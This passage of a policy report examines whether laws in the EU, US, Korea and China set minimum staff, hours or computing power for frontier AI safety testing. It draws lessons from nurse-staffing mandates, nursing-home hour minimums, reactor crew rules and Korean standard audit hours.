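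In a statement accompanying the chapter, the experts who chaired its drafting proposed a headcount for the regulator. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had assumed the chapter would cover five to 15 providers, so a 100-person unit would have roughly seven to 20 safety officials for each. They also wanted the Commission to recruit faster and pay technical experts more, because officials can enforce a vague standard such as "adequate staffing" only if they know enough to dispute a company's claims.

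### American state laws

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 consist mainly of process rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares all three with other approaches and finds a shared emphasis on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer explains how it will assess and manage severe risks.

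Shortly before SB 53 became law, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. None of these duties specifies an amount of testing. A developer with two testers and one with two hundred could both comply if each had a suitable framework and followed it. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and SB 315 are similar, and neither appears to set a minimum for staff or hours.

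SB 53's current penalties would also be a weak deterrent against breaking such a minimum. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At $250 an hour, a company that completely ignored a 4,000-hour minimum would save $1 million, enough to cover one maximum fine each time the state caught it.

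### Federal bills and the White House accord

The US has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. An auditor can report that a company has too few testers, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company hire more.

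The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, goes considerably further. Large frontier developers would have to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months.

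The bill's provisions on frameworks, audits and verifiers include no minimum for staff, hours or computing power. A developer could put a minimum in its framework, and the auditor would then check whether it had complied. But the developer would have little reason to do so, because each day of a violation could cost it up to $1 million, and a promise of 4,000 hours of testing is much easier to break than a promise of "adequate" testing. Mandatory frameworks may therefore discourage companies from committing to specific numbers.

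Regulations could still set a minimum number of hours. The bill instructs the responsible official at the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments. It doesn't mention hours for either, but the official might be able to require verifiers to spend a certain amount of time on each assessment. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to describe their staff's technical qualifications, and every assessment report would have to disclose any material limit on the verifier's access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough licensed verifiers to meet demand. That information would matter to anyone setting a minimum number of hours, because verifiers couldn't honestly meet it if there were too few qualified people to do the work.

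The bill would also require companies to add up their AI spending to see whether they exceed its thresholds. The total includes security and evaluation as well as training and development, so no one could tell from it how much went on testing. A rule that reserved a share of research spending for safety, such as the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed, would require companies to account for safety spending separately.

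Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, the AEGIS Act. A company spokesperson told AFP that developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The law firm Baker Botts also lists duties to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). As described, none of these duties specifies a minimum amount of work. The draft builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which similarly calls for developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and show how they have reduced them.

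The AEGIS draft would make it difficult to act against a company for testing too little. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it threatened foreseeable and imminent harm of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Limited testing produces little evidence of danger, so the least-tested model could be the hardest to block. External evaluators would provide some protection, because they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. However, they can report only the risks they have had time to find.

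Other proposals in Congress range from reporting duties to a pause on development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes, among others, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The first would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the second would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. None of the frontier-safety bills it describes sets an amount of staff, hours or computing power for testing.

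A broader duty to prevent harm might regulate safety resources indirectly. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company might offer its staffing records as part of that proof, and the secretary might ask why a competitor had three times as many testers. Over several years, such comparisons could produce an informal minimum, but in the first few cases nobody would know how many testers counted as reasonable.

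Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. The first US rule setting minimum safety resources could therefore come from a state, unless a federal law overrides state rules, as the AEGIS draft would in some areas.

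### Korea and China

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models that use the most computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It does not appear to specify how many staff or hours this work must have.

China comes closer to a numerical minimum, but largely for tests of prohibited content. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires providers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. If people check the answers by hand, they must sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. At three minutes each, checking 1,000 answers would take 50 hours. The standard can set these numbers because a reviewer can recognise prohibited content by reading an answer. Finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack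 or conceal its abilities is much more open-ended, and a fixed number of questions would not be enough.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In the most prominent numerical pledge by a company, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023. That wording did not cover computing power secured later. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

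Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. One of them said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the share. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most in the final year.

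If the computing power secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of work a year, the team would get 20 units in the first year on one of these readings, five on another and perhaps only one on the third. Under the third reading, OpenAI could also have refused almost every early request without breaking the pledge. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the pledge was for research, not for testing models before release. But the pledge was too ambiguous for even an auditor to check. OpenAI published neither a baseline nor a timetable, and nobody outside the company had a right to inspect its allocation. A legal minimum would have to set a baseline and a timetable and give outsiders a right of inspection.

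### How much time testers get

Companies rarely publish how much labour goes into a test, so most of the evidence is about how long testing lasts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, after previously giving them months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had six months, and another tester of that model recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

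Both accounts could be true. Software can now run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But software can't as easily shorten the time people need to notice something odd, think of a new test and try it. If a capability takes two months to find, even the 20 business days in the European code would probably be too few.

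*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. A week is about a quarter of the code's example period of 20 business days. Six full-time testers would supply 240 hours in a five-day week and 960 hours in 20 business days. The paper at one point describes the 20 days as a requirement of the code, but the code gives the figure only as an example, so these shorter periods would not automatically breach it.

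Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools and public benchmarks, but usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model or repeat tests that failed. More time makes hidden capabilities easier to find, and it makes false alarms less likely because evaluators can check surprising results. But a longer evaluation may delay the release and take up more of the developer's staff time. The developer may also change the model during the 20 days and release a different version from the one the evaluators examined. A rule setting a minimum period would need to specify how finished a model must be when the period starts.

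The value of an hour of testing also depends on what the testers can access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | What evaluators can do | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to the model and read its outputs, with minimal background information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
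| AL2 | Also observe some of the model's internal workings and retrain it on their own data, with substantial information | State of the art | A significant increase in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings in full, with comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Under AL1, a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may be unable to answer it or may have learned to refuse. Evaluators who can retrain the model may quickly find out which, while others could spend weeks rewording the question. A minimum-hours rule that ignored access would count both groups' hours equally. Deeper access also makes it more likely that outsiders will leak or steal commercial secrets, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit it. Charnock and colleagues believe that technical controls and confidentiality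 agreements can probably keep this risk manageable, but setting up those controls also takes the developer's staff time.

### How many people work on safety

Reliable staffing figures are even scarcer. The best-known is an estimate from one former OpenAI governance researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate is now more than two years old, covered only people concerned with long-term dangers, and didn't separate those who tested models from those who did research. OpenAI might have counted differently, for instance by including staff who build filters for harmful content.

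The proposed federal rules would not produce a better count of safety staff or hours either. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish information about each new model, including its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement, but not how many people did the work or how many hours they spent. Reporting these figures would add little work and would give a future regulator the baseline it needs to set a minimum.

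In August 2026 Anthropic showed how quickly a large company can redeploy staff when it transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would supply 300,000 hours, or 75 times the illustrative 4,000-hour floor for one model. But that work could include little safety testing. Protecting a model from theft and keeping a service running are useful tasks that don't reveal what the model can do. If a law required a minimum number of "safety staff" but didn't define the term, Anthropic could plausibly count all 150 without adding any testers.

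## Have minimum staffing rules made hospitals, nursing homes and reactors safer?

No AI law sets a minimum for safety testing, so nobody can yet study the effects of one. The best substitute is evidence from health care, where several governments have set minimum staffing levels and researchers have compared institutions that had to hire with others that didn't. These rules have usually raised staffing, but it is less certain that they made patients safer. The main study of California's hospitals found no benefit, the main study of Queensland's found a large one, and studies of nursing homes disagree.

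### Hospital nurse ratios

Hospitals with more nurses per patient tend to have fewer deaths, but the nurses may not be the reason. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better equipment and managers. Hospitals also put extra nurses where patients are sickest, which makes nurses look less useful than they are. A staffing law helps researchers with both problems because it forces only some hospitals to hire more nurses.

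California passed such a law in 1999, effective January 2004. It allowed no more than five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, compared 294 hospitals before and after the change. Their main outcome was "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, who die. In the table, "before" means 2000–2002 and "after" means 2005–2006.

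| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Average before | Average after | Failure to rescue before | Failure to rescue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The worst-staffed hospitals increased nursing time per patient by about 50 per cent. Their failure-to-rescue rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the rate fell by 3.3 points in the best-staffed hospitals, where staffing hardly changed. Something other than the law was evidently making all these hospitals safer.

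To isolate the law's effect, Cook and colleagues used each hospital's distance from the legal limit in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change. They found that the predicted change had almost no effect on deaths. They reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012).

The 2010 paper's estimate is close to zero, but its results don't rule out a moderate benefit, only make a large one unlikely. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 1.0 percentage point for each patient taken off a nurse's load to a rise of about 1.1 points. A fall of one point would be about 6 per cent of the rate before the law.

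It is also unclear where the extra nurses came from. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) confirms that staffing on the regulated wards rose substantially, but two national surveys showed no effect on the total number of registered nurses in California's hospitals or their hours. Hospitals may have moved nurses from work that didn't count towards the ratio, or changed how they reported hours. However, a study in *Health Affairs* found that the law added about half an hour of nursing per patient day and that hospitals kept using highly skilled nurses, according to the trade publication Becker's ASC.

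Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected public hospitals in 2016. The day-shift minimum was one nurse to four patients, according to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of the selected hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients without a minimum ratio. It used the records of about 489,000 patients from 2016 and 2018 and a survey of 17,010 nurses about staffing.

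Patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11 per cent in the regulated hospitals (confidence interval 5 to 16 per cent) and rose by 7 per cent in the comparison hospitals, though the rise was not statistically significant. Readmissions within a week stayed level in the regulated hospitals and rose by 6 per cent in the comparison hospitals. Stays shortened in both groups, but by more in the regulated hospitals. McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7 per cent, and that the hospitals saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

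These figures suggest that the ratios helped, but staffing may not explain the whole improvement. The odds of death in the regulated hospitals fell by about 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. At 7 per cent per patient, that would take two and a half fewer patients per nurse, more than the difference between six patients and four. The state had selected the regulated hospitals, so they may have been improving in other ways too. A comparison of only two years can't show whether the two groups were already following different trends. Queensland Health, the state health department, helped fund the study.

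### Hours of care in nursing homes

Nursing home rules are closer to a minimum for safety testing hours, because they usually require a minimum number of hours of care per resident per day. The staff range from registered nurses, who have the most training, through practical nurses to aides, who help residents wash, dress and eat.

A minimum staffing rule in California increased aides' hours in nursing homes by 10 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent in some homes, but *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) found no effect on residents' health or on the homes' overall quality. The paper compared homes that had been far below the minimum with homes that had been just short of it. Homes far below the minimum had to hire more staff, so they should have improved more if the extra staff improved care.

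Min Chen and David Grabowski reached a more favourable conclusion in 2015. They compared nursing homes in California and Ohio, which had changed their minimums, with homes in states that had none. Their data covered 1996 to 2006 and included more than 45,000 annual observations of homes. Total nursing hours rose by about 5 per cent, inspectors cited homes for fewer severe failings, and some conditions that need intensive nursing became less common. But McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry, reports that many homes also employed fewer registered nurses relative to practical nurses and aides, and cut staff who don't provide direct care.

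The homes had a financial reason for both reactions. The rules counted an hour from an aide the same as an hour from a registered nurse, so the cheapest way to comply was to hire aides. They didn't count indirect care staff, so a home could recover some of the cost by employing fewer of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift towards the work that the rules count. An AI law that treated every testing hour alike would give a company the same incentive to hire the least expensive testers.

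A larger study from March 2026 found a similar pattern in the grades of staff that homes added. Rachel Werner and colleagues followed nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. State minimums raised staffing, mainly of practical nurses and aides, without causing homes to close. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the study did not investigate whether homes had cut other departments, such as housekeeping.

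### Why the results differ

A minimum can only help where it makes institutions hire. Half of the 294 Californian hospitals already had five or fewer patients per nurse, so the law required little of them. In Queensland, among the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing figures, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21. But the size of the staffing change can't fully explain the results, since California's worst-staffed hospitals changed their staffing a great deal and still improved no faster than the rest.

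Compliance doesn't always depend on fines. California's health department could only ask a hospital that broke the rule for a plan to correct the problem, yet staffing rose. In Korea, by contrast, *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* found that about a third of the hospitals it studied did not meet the legal minimum for nurses. New York has required nursing homes to provide 3.5 hours of care per resident per day since April 2022 and can fine them $2,000 a day. London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect*, a promotional article that relays trade-press reports, says that roughly half of homes are below the standard and that the state imposed its first fines only in 2026, on 45 homes.

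Staff qualifications probably matter too. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* examined 626,313 admissions to English hospitals. For each of a patient's first five days on which the ward had fewer registered-nurse hours than usual, the risk of death was 8 per cent higher. This is a correlation, and wards may be short of nurses on days that are dangerous for other reasons. But if registered nurses prevent deaths by spotting trouble early, a rule that mainly adds aides could increase total hours without preventing those deaths. Matsudaira's result for aides therefore doesn't show that adding registered nurses would have made no difference.

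Researchers also measured different outcomes, one of which was misleading. Cook and colleagues had intended to study bedsores, which careful nursing can prevent. In the best-staffed hospitals, the recorded rate rose from 2.4 to 3.1 per cent, although staffing hardly changed and fewer patients with complications died. They thought the most likely explanation was better diagnosis, since lawsuits and changes in payment had made well-run hospitals more alert to sores that patients already had on arrival. They therefore stopped using bedsores to judge the law. AI testing has the same problem, because a developer that searches harder for dangerous behaviour will find more of it. A regulator that compared companies by the number of problems they reported could wrongly conclude that the most careful developer was the most dangerous.

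The two hospital studies have different headline results, but both are broadly consistent with a modest benefit from each additional nurse. Queensland's estimate is a 7 per cent reduction in the odds of death per patient, with an interval of 1 to 14 per cent, while California's interval extends to a reduction of about 6 per cent. However, the Queensland figure covers all deaths within 30 days, while the California figure covers only deaths after certain complications.

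Cook and colleagues suggest another possibility, that nurses improve safety only alongside other things a good hospital has. A nurse who notices sepsis early saves the patient only if a doctor comes quickly and the right drug is available. Well-run hospitals may employ more nurses because they can act on what the nurses notice. A law can make a badly run hospital match their staffing, but the extra nurses may achieve less there.

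### Revenue shares and bonus payments

Some reformers would regulate the share of revenue that nursing homes spend on staff. Bowblis, Brunt and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Nursing Home Spending And Staff Levels*, show why this can fail to produce more care. The median US home spent 33.9 per cent of its revenue on nursing staff in 2019 and provided 3.67 hours of care per resident per day. Homes that rely heavily on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, spent a larger share, 35.6 per cent, but provided only 3.32 hours (TechTarget, *Higher Spending on Nursing Home Staff is Not Tied to Better Staffing*).

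Medicaid pays less than other sources, so homes that rely on it can spend a larger share of their revenue on staff and still provide fewer hours of care. If staff cost $30 an hour, a home that takes in $250 per resident per day and spends 40 per cent of it on staff can buy 3.3 hours of care, while a home that takes in $350 and spends 33 per cent can buy nearly 3.9. A home can also raise its share by paying the same staff more, which adds no hours. *Nursing home staffing expenditures and levels*, a follow-up study, also found that homes where Medicaid covered at least 86 per cent of resident days spent a larger share of revenue on staffing (41.5 per cent) than homes where it covered less than half (36.9 per cent).

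The same arithmetic applies to proposals for a minimum share of AI research spending. At $250 an hour, a developer that spent 10 per cent of a $300 million research budget on testing could buy 120,000 hours. A competitor that spent only 5 per cent of a $3 billion budget could buy 600,000. If their models were equally dangerous, the first developer would do a fifth as much testing as the second for the same level of danger, despite spending twice the share of its budget.

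Bowblis and colleagues also separate hours worked from hours paid. The median home paid for 4.08 hours per resident per day, about 11 per cent more than its staff worked, because the total included breaks and other time away from residents. If a 4,000-hour testing requirement counted paid time, an AI developer could report honestly and still meet it with several hundred fewer hours of actual testing.

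From 2022, Illinois paid nursing homes a bonus of up to $38.68 per Medicaid resident per day, depending on how their staffing compared with their residents' needs. The bonus raised nurse staffing by 12.2 per cent, more than the average increases from legal minimums found by Matsudaira and by Chen and Grabowski. In *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing*, Olenski, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 2.56 million health assessments of long-term residents. They compared Illinois homes that had many Medicaid residents with similar homes in other states, and separately with Illinois homes that had fewer.

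In the comparison with other states, the share of residents who went to hospital within 90 days fell by 0.51 percentage points, or about 4 per cent of the average. The confidence interval of 0.01 to 1.01 points barely excludes no effect. The result of the comparison within Illinois was broadly similar. Olenski and colleagues calculate that a similar nationwide reform would prevent 6,142 hospitalisations a year.

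Residents also appeared to need less help with daily tasks, but the bonus makes this result hard to trust. A home could earn more by recording its residents as healthier than they were, because its staffing would then look higher relative to their needs. An AI law that required more testing for more dangerous models would create a similar incentive, since a developer could reduce its required testing hours by rating its model as low-risk.

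### The federal minimum that never took effect

The most ambitious US staffing rule failed before anyone could measure its effects. In April 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main public health insurance programmes, set a national minimum for nursing homes. Each home would have had to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides (CMS, 2024). A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours a day, with at least 55 from registered nurses and 245 from aides, and any nursing staff could have worked the other 48. Every home would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times.

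The rule set separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, which limited the substitution that Chen and Grabowski had found, but it did not cover indirect care staff.

CMS drew on a study by the consultancy Abt Associates and other evidence to set the hours, but they were also a compromise. Experts had earlier recommended 4.1 hours. EPI, a US think tank that criticised the lower figure, quotes CMS as wanting "achievable staffing targets" while the industry recovered from the pandemic. Even so, only 16.7 per cent of homes met the proposed standard, fewer than the 19.4 per cent that met the 4.1-hour one. Most fell short because they lacked a registered nurse around the clock, a condition that was harder to meet than the minimum hours.

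CMS expected the final rule to increase staffing in more than 79 per cent of homes, according to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Federal Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2024). A senior official of the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, told the journalist Paula Span that the rule required 100,000 additional caregivers who "simply don't exist" (*These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care*). The association had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection would be serious in AI too, where qualified testers are scarce and a law can't increase their number by the date it takes effect.

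Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, and two federal district courts found that CMS had exceeded its authority, as Span reports. Congress had required a registered nurse for only eight hours a day and otherwise only staffing "sufficient" to meet residents' needs. An AI regulator could face the same challenge if its law required "adequate" testing and it set a minimum number of hours. An official who used the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum could face it too, since the bill doesn't mention hours.

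In July 2025 Congress barred the government from enforcing the 2024 rule's fixed staffing hours until 30 September 2034. CMS cited that law as its reason for withdrawing them in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (December 2025). According to AHA's *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements* (2025), CMS went back to requiring a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. It kept the 2024 rule's requirement that each home assess its residents' needs and the resources required to meet them.

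The reporting duties may not last either. The 2024 rule also required states to report what share of Medicaid payments went on pay for care staff, but in November 2026 CMS proposed dropping this requirement. LeadingAge, quoted in Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026), argues that the percentage is misleading because homes have other legitimate ways to spend money on quality. It also worries that removing the reports will lead to misguided policy. The same proposal would change the role of direct care staff in a home's assessment, according to National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* (2026).

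*CT members of Congress push to reinstate minimum staffing rule* (Udoma, 2026) reports on a Senate bill to restore the federal minimum. The change of control in Congress in January 2027 may help such a bill, though President Trump, whose administration repealed the rule, could veto it. Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia have some staffing standards of their own. Campaigners often cite a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the federal rule would have saved about 13,000 lives a year. The rule was never put into practice, so nobody can check that projection against actual results, and studies of state minimums give only mixed support for a benefit that large.

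### Reactor control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift (10 CFR 50.54(m)), but it can exempt a company that demonstrates a smaller crew can cope. A plant with one running reactor needs four operators, two of them senior. To justify a smaller crew, a company analyses the tasks in normal running and in emergencies, estimates the workload, and tests crews on a simulator. NuScale, which designs small reactors, won approval in this way for six operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room.

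We can't tell from this evidence whether the rule has made reactors safer, because the rule applies to every US plant and serious accidents are very rare. But an AI rule could copy its exemption process, which puts the burden of proof on the company. A developer that wanted to test for 2,000 hours instead of 4,000 would have to show that 2,000 was enough, perhaps by having its testers look for flaws deliberately planted in a model. This test might be less reliable than a reactor simulator, which can reproduce known emergencies, because planted flaws might be much easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of.

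### From nursing to testing

Researchers could evaluate California's law because the state had hundreds of hospitals and recorded which patients died. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the disasters that testing should prevent may never have happened. Safety is hard to observe, which is the main argument for regulating hours, but it also means that a regulator might never find out whether the hours had helped. A minimum for AI testing hours could therefore stay in force for decades even if it achieved as little as California's ratio appeared to.

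The main weakness of the comparison is that AI safety testers don't prevent harm directly. A nurse who turns an immobile patient helps to prevent a bedsore, but a tester who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen prevents nothing until someone repairs the model, restricts it or delays its release. The closest equivalent in a hospital is a nurse who spots a complication and calls a doctor. Failure to rescue partly measures how well nurses and doctors do this, and Cook and colleagues found no benefit from the law on that outcome.

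In the earlier worked example, a company that tested for 1,386 hours found the flaw half the time, and one that tested for 9,210 hours found it 99 per cent of the time. Suppose managers at both companies act on only half of what their testers find. The first company would then prevent 25 per cent of the harm and the second 49.5 per cent. The first company could also prevent 49.5 per cent, without more testing, if its managers acted on 99 per cent of the findings.

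## What happened when regulators set hours or headcount for checking work?

Auditors resemble safety testers more closely than nurses do. They look for errors in a company's accounts that the company then has to correct, much as a developer has to act on what its testers find. South Korea has had standard hours for company audits since 2019. Hours and fees rose considerably, but it is much less clear that the audits improved. Korea also used to set minimum shares for security staff and spending at financial firms, and recent hacks have revived the argument over how much these firms should spend.

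### How Korea calculates audit hours

After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering in 2015, critics blamed poor audits partly on auditors spending too little time on them. South Korea's parliament passed a reform in 2017, and in February 2019 the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants published the first standard hours under the new law. The institute is the auditors' professional body, so auditors help decide how many hours of their own work clients need. The law requires the institute to review the figures every three years.

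Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports that the institute sorts companies into 11 groups, mainly by size and stock-market listing, and gives each company a basic number of hours for its size and industry. It then adjusts this number for factors such as the number of subsidiaries, the proportion of high-risk accounts, a loss in the current year or a change of auditor. The final figure also depends on the audit team and the company's particular circumstances.

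Limits on yearly changes made the introduction more gradual. According to Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, the standard could not exceed 150 per cent of the hours worked in the previous year, or 130 per cent in the first year for companies with assets below 2 trillion won. It also could not fall below the previous year's hours. If an auditor spent 1,000 hours on a mid-sized company in 2018 and the formula gave 1,600, the standard for 2019 would be at most 1,300. If the formula gave only 800, the standard would stay at 1,000. A drawback of the lower limit is that an auditor who works extra hours in a difficult year raises the minimum for the next one.

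The largest companies had to meet the standard in full from 2019. It was phased in for smaller ones, and companies with assets below 20 billion won were exempt. The largest also needed 40 per cent more hours for a new audit of their internal financial controls, so a company whose accounts required 10,000 hours would need 14,000 in total.

The standard is more than advice but less than a strict legal minimum. If the actual hours fall far short, the authorities may choose the company's auditor, and the current auditor may lose the client. One business official complained to Asia Business Daily that companies had to treat a rough reference figure as a minimum. The Korean Accounting Association, which reviewed the reform, agreed that the hours should not apply uniformly to every company and wanted the rules to describe them clearly as guidelines.

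Many audits still take fewer hours than the standard. 최, 조 and colleagues (2026), in *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토*, estimated the standard hours for individual companies and compared them with the hours auditors worked. Auditors generally spent more hours than the standard on listed companies and fewer on unlisted ones. The standard may therefore no longer require any extra work for many listed companies.

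### Hours, fees and the pull of an average

The Korean Accounting Association's review compared average audits before and after the change.

| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per audit | 1,527 | 2,050 | +34% |
| Fee per audit | 115.6 million won | 190.7 million won | +65% |
| Fee per hour | 78,900 won | 94,000 won | +19% |

Fees rose almost twice as fast as hours because each hour also became more expensive. A shortage of auditors may explain part of the higher rate, but the same reform also increased auditors' legal responsibilities, for which they could charge more. If an AI rule suddenly raised demand for qualified testers, their rates could rise too, making the rule more expensive than the extra hours would be at existing rates.

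Korean auditors had responded to published figures even without a penalty for ignoring them. From 2011 to 2014 the institute published average hours by industry and company size. Kim and Jeong describe two studies of these averages. Park and Cho found that hours rose most where auditors had previously worked less than the published figure. Shin and Jeong found that auditors who worked more than the average cut their hours year after year. A published figure can therefore become a target even for the most thorough auditors.

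박 and 곽 (2018), in *한국공인회계사회의 평균감사투입시간 제공효과 분석*, concluded that the institute's average audit hours had an important influence on auditors, but that disclosing each audit's actual hours had no significant effect. A reader who sees that an audit took 900 hours may not know whether that is a lot. Requiring AI developers to publish their testing hours could similarly have little effect if nobody provided a figure to compare them with.

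### Did the audits get better?

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they use substitutes. The main one in the Korean studies is based on accruals, the gap between a company's profit and its cash from operations. A sale on credit, for example, adds to profit before the customer pays. Some accruals are a normal part of business, but managers can also adjust the estimates behind them to make results look better, and a good auditor should limit this.

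Kim and Jeong used a standard statistical model to estimate normal accruals:

TA/A = b₁ × (1/A) + b₂ × (ΔREV − ΔAR)/A + b₃ × PPE/A + e

TA is total accruals, A is the previous year's assets, ΔREV is the change in sales, ΔAR is the change in what customers owe, and PPE is property and equipment, excluding land and unfinished construction. The remainder, e, is the part the model cannot explain, called discretionary accruals. Suppose a company with assets of 100 billion won has accruals of 9 billion and the model predicts 4 billion. Its discretionary accruals are 5 billion won, or 0.05 of its assets. Kim and Jeong ignored whether this number was positive or negative and took a smaller one to mean a better audit.

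They compared 2018 with 2019 using 3,928 annual observations of listed companies. The measure averaged 0.077 over the two years. After they adjusted for differences such as size, debt and profitability, it was 0.011 lower in 2019, a fall of about one-seventh of the average.

However, Kim and Jeong had no comparison group of companies outside the system. The reform also introduced tougher penalties for fraud, changes in how companies got their auditors, and the audit of internal controls, any of which could have made managers more careful. Discretionary accruals are also an indirect measure. An honest company can have large ones in an unusual year, and an auditor can miss a serious fraud that barely affects them.

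The average also hides a nearly even split. Of the 1,936 companies that Kim and Jeong could follow across both years, 984 got worse on this measure and 952 got better. They dropped the 984 before testing whether extra hours explained the improvement, so this second test can show whether companies that improved more had received more extra hours than those that improved less, but not whether companies that improved had received more than those that got worse.

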